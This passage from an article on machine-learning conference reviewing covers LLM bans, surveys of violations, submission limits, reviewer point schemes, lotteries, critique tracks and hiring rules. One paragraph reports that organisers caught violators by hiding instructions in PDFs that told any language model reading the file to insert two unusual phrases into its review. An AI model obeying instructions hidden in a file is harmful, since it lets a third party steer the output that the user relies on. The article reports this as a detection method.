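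In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers banned from using language models (22.5%) admitted using one. Of the reviewers allowed limited use, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Common explanations were too much work, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

The true share of violations could be higher, because the organisers excluded reviewers they had already caught and some respondents may not have wanted to confess even anonymously. It could also be lower, because people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The detector Pangram classed more than half of the reviews under the ban as at least partly AI-written, but detectors often misjudge text that a person wrote and a program polished.

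The organisers caught some violators by hiding instructions in the PDFs for any language model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Shah, Gorman and Kamath, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the ban. If survey respondents were typical, about 2,450 other reviewers broke it without getting caught, so roughly one in seven violators was detected. Reviewers who used AI only to polish their own text were unlikely to be caught, because they never uploaded the PDF.

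Some reviewers also complied for reasons other than fear of punishment. Among those who hadn't used a language model and gave a reason, 62% mentioned following the policy, and 22% mentioned wanting to keep their own judgement and responsibility for the review.

Authors may be less likely to follow a rule that affects their own papers. For its 2026 position-paper track, NeurIPS required people to write most of the text themselves, but according to 机器之心, the AI-text detector Pangram gave 273 of the 971 submissions (28%) an AI score of 100%. NeurIPS cautions that such results depend on the detector's settings. In another track, a different setting cut the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

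Limits on submissions are much easier to enforce than a ban on AI because organisers can count an author's papers, though they can't easily tell whether each author contributed to them.

### Points, duties and lotteries

ICML also threatened penalties for abusive submissions. Agarwal and colleagues required authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions, to discourage them from splitting one piece of work into several papers. If a paper broke the rules, the organisers could reject every submission by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about the violation. This gives group leaders a strong reason to check the papers they put their names on, but the penalty is too severe for ordinary bad behaviour.

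Zhong makes the same point about reviewing. In 2025 CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviewing or written terrible reviews. Most bad reviews are less extreme, for example making a vague demand for more experiments, and go unpunished. Zhong calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison", because people without the time or interest will do as little as they can.

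Zhong would instead reward reviewers with points to spend at several conferences. A normal review might earn one point and an emergency review two. Reviewers could exchange five points for an exemption from a reviewing duty, 50 for an extra expert opinion on a disputed paper and 100 for free registration. Nobody could buy or transfer points. These values are illustrations, and Zhong thinks conferences should set their own.

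A conference could require a deposit of ten points with each submission and keep it only if the paper was clearly not ready. Authors would lose an average of half a point by submitting a paper with a 5% chance of that outcome, and eight points by submitting one with an 80% chance. IJCAI's $100 fee, by contrast, is the same for good and bad papers. A deposit also suits reviewers' abilities, because they are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

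Newcomers can't earn points until somebody trusts them to review, so Zhong would give them a starting balance and milder penalties. People with more free time would still earn more. Friends or rivals might also abuse any system in which reviewers vote to deduct each other's points, so Zhong would require near-unanimous votes and allow appeals.

Nobody has tried the scheme. A conference could test it by offering points to a random half of its reviewers. Zhong writes that conferences can't go back and test different measures against each other, but ICML randomised a reviewing policy the same year.

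ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main language-processing conferences, will apply a stricter rule to papers submitted from October 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires each paper to come with a qualified reviewer or chair, and papers without one must enter a lottery for any spare places. In May 2026, 38% of about 17,000 submissions came from authors with no available publication record.

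This rule limits the reviewing load directly, whereas ICLR's limits let it keep growing as more people submit. But a good paper by a newcomer may lose the lottery without anyone reading it. ACL Rolling Review plans to mentor people who aren't yet qualified to review.

Tang and colleagues used a game-theory model to ask whether authors would enter such a lottery voluntarily. Authors who enter accept a 10% chance of immediate rejection, and these rejections leave reviewers more time for the remaining papers. Authors with weak papers have little to lose, so they enter first. If authors care only about their own publications, almost none enter. If they care much more about the quality of the literature, enough enter to achieve over 80% of the possible improvement.

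That result depends on an optimistic assumption, used in most of the analysis, that reviewers' errors are proportional to the eighth power of the number of papers, so removing 10% of papers cuts errors by 57%. Such a strong effect is hard to believe because Huang's estimates for ICLR show no reliable trend in disagreement between reviewers over nine years of rapid growth.

### Credit for finding mistakes

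Conferences could also reward people for checking published work. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a track for papers that challenge earlier ones.

Some researchers argue that the largest conferences have no good way to correct published papers. In 2022, ICML gave an award to a paper claiming that a method of condensing datasets protected privacy. Other researchers replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, but the conference had no official place for the reply. In another case, a researcher discovered that a new training method had looked good only because the method it was compared with was badly tuned. He never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

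Critiques also attract little attention when researchers publish them elsewhere. One in the online journal *Distill* received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. The original paper may have been more useful, but a researcher who needs citations would still notice the difference.

Under Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal, the criticised authors could take part in reviewing critiques of their work. Their involvement should help catch unfair attacks, though they also have an interest in seeing the critique rejected. A new section for critiques might attract trivial refutations from people who want another publication, especially now that an AI agent can check a single result for about $12. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot.

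In a smaller change, NeurIPS now has authors choose a contribution type, and reviewers judge a paper's novelty by the standards of that type, according to *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026). This gives papers on negative results and shared infrastructure a better chance of acceptance. NeurIPS also had a reproducibility track in 2026.

To see whether such changes increase checking, researchers would have to count checks over several years, including those published elsewhere. Otherwise, a new track might appear successful just because authors sent it papers they would have written anyway.

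### Changing what employers count

A conference can make it harder to submit a paper, but it can't change how much the paper helps its author get a job. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal by a group of theory faculty to change how hiring committees evaluate candidates' work. The group urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any earlier works, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

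Such a limit would affect far more people than ICLR's. It would apply to anyone with four recent papers, whereas fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors had exceeded 20. It would also cover papers from every conference, so authors couldn't avoid it by submitting elsewhere.

In the earlier example of careful and quick papers, five years of careful work yields about 4.7 acceptances on average, and five years of quick work about 9.9. Either is enough to fill a list of three, so the candidate with the better papers should win. But writing many papers could still be an advantage if committees looked for signs of quality that depend partly on luck. In ICML's experiment, about 2% of submissions earned a distinction called a spotlight. If every paper had that chance, someone with ten submissions would have an 18% chance of at least one spotlight, compared with 8% for someone with four. Testing candidates'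 understanding would help only if committees gave the test more weight than the spotlight.

Nobody can enforce the three-paper limit either. The Computing Research Association gave similar advice in 2015, and submissions have grown greatly since. A committee that follows the advice must also read more. At two hours per paper, it would need 120 hours to read three papers by each of 20 shortlisted candidates, but only minutes to count their papers, so committees may keep counting even if most members dislike it.

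IJCAI offers a rare hint of what happens when an official measure of a paper's value changes. The China Computer Federation moved the conference from the top class of its list to the second. Chinese universities use the list to decide promotions and assess performance, according to 雷峰网. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers in 2026, and the outlet concludes that people may have overestimated the list's influence.

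That conclusion is premature. The outlet doesn't give China's total for the previous year or say how many authors knew about the downgrade when they submitted. Universities may also have been slow to change their rules. The number of AI papers was rising so quickly that submissions could have grown even if the downgrade deterred many people.

A better test would follow departments that adopt the three-paper limit in different years. If students in those fields started submitting fewer papers or taking on longer projects, while similar students elsewhere didn't, that would be good evidence that employers' habits drive the number of papers. Students apply to many departments at once, so a rule change at only a few might not affect their plans.
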